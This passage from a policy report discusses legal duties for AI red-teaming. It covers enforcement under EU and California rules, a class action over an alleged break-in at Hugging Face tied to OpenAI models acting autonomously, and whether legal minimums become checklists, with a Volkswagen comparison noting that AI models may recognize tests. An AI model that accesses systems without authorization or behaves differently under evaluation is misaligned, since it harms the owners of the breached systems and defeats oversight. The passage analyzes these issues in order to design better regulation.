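| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | Yes |
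| Illinois SB 315 | Risk assessment under the company's framework | Annual independent audit | Framework, model reports and audit information | Yes |

### Enforcement so far

Neither the European Commission nor California's attorney general appears to have announced a penalty under these rules by early December 2026. That isn't surprising in Europe, where the Commission has had its powers for only four months. California has had longer, and the Midas Project has given the state a specific allegation to examine.

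The most direct legal challenge is a private class action against OpenAI, which Duball reports was filed in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs are relying on a California law against unauthorized access to computers, because SB 53 doesn't let members of the public sue a developer for violating its framework. They argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying its models acted autonomously. If they win, developers will have a strong financial reason to contain their tests, but the court won't have ruled on how anyone should red-team.

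Anthropic warned investors of this risk in its share prospectus, citing "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and noting that it is unclear which laws apply. But lawsuits can also make testing worse. In American courts, the other side can usually demand a company's internal documents, so a frank red-team report about an unfixed flaw could become evidence against the company. Some managers will respond by fixing the flaw, and others by asking testers to write less down. A duty to document tests, such as the one in Article 55, makes the second response riskier.

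### A minimum or a checklist?

The best argument for a legal minimum is that it applies to companies that would rather not test. A developer can decline to sign an accord, leave an industry body or stop inviting evaluators, but it can't opt out of Article 55 if it wants to sell a covered model in Europe. A minimum also protects careful companies from competitors that save money by testing less. The e-commerce engineer told Ren and colleagues that her company aimed to be "the second least" compliant. She was describing a market in which regulators were unlikely to single anyone out.

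Testers can also do only the minimum, as some in China did when they worked through lists of banned terms. CSET describes the European Code as a minimum standard that may influence expectations around the world. If it does, developers everywhere might test for the risks it names and pay less attention to others.

Car emissions illustrate both arguments. Regulators relied on a standard laboratory test for diesel cars, and Volkswagen installed software that detected the test and reduced pollution only while it was running. The cars passed for years, until researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on real roads. The fixed test had failed, but because the emissions limit was a legal one, Volkswagen had to pay billions of dollars, whereas breaking a voluntary standard would have brought only bad publicity.

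AI models may recognize a test without anyone having programmed them to, so a fixed list of prompts is an even weaker basis for a law than a fixed test for cars. European legislators instead required methods that reflect the state of the art. This lets the duty grow as testers learn more, but it is harder to enforce because a company can dispute what the state of the art was in a given month. California also avoided a fixed list, by letting companies write their own rules. Violations of those rules can be clear, but companies can choose rules that are easy to follow.

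The danger of a checklist is therefore real, but it mainly affects how the law should be written. A legislature could set rules for the parts of testing that don't depend on the latest attack. It could require companies to report the number of attempts and failures, give outside testers a minimum amount of time, name the person who accepted each unrepaired risk, and send the results to a regulator before release. Testers would still choose the attacks, and a regulator could rerun a few of them without notice. These rules wouldn't guarantee good testing, but they would force a company that deliberately tested badly to leave evidence of it.
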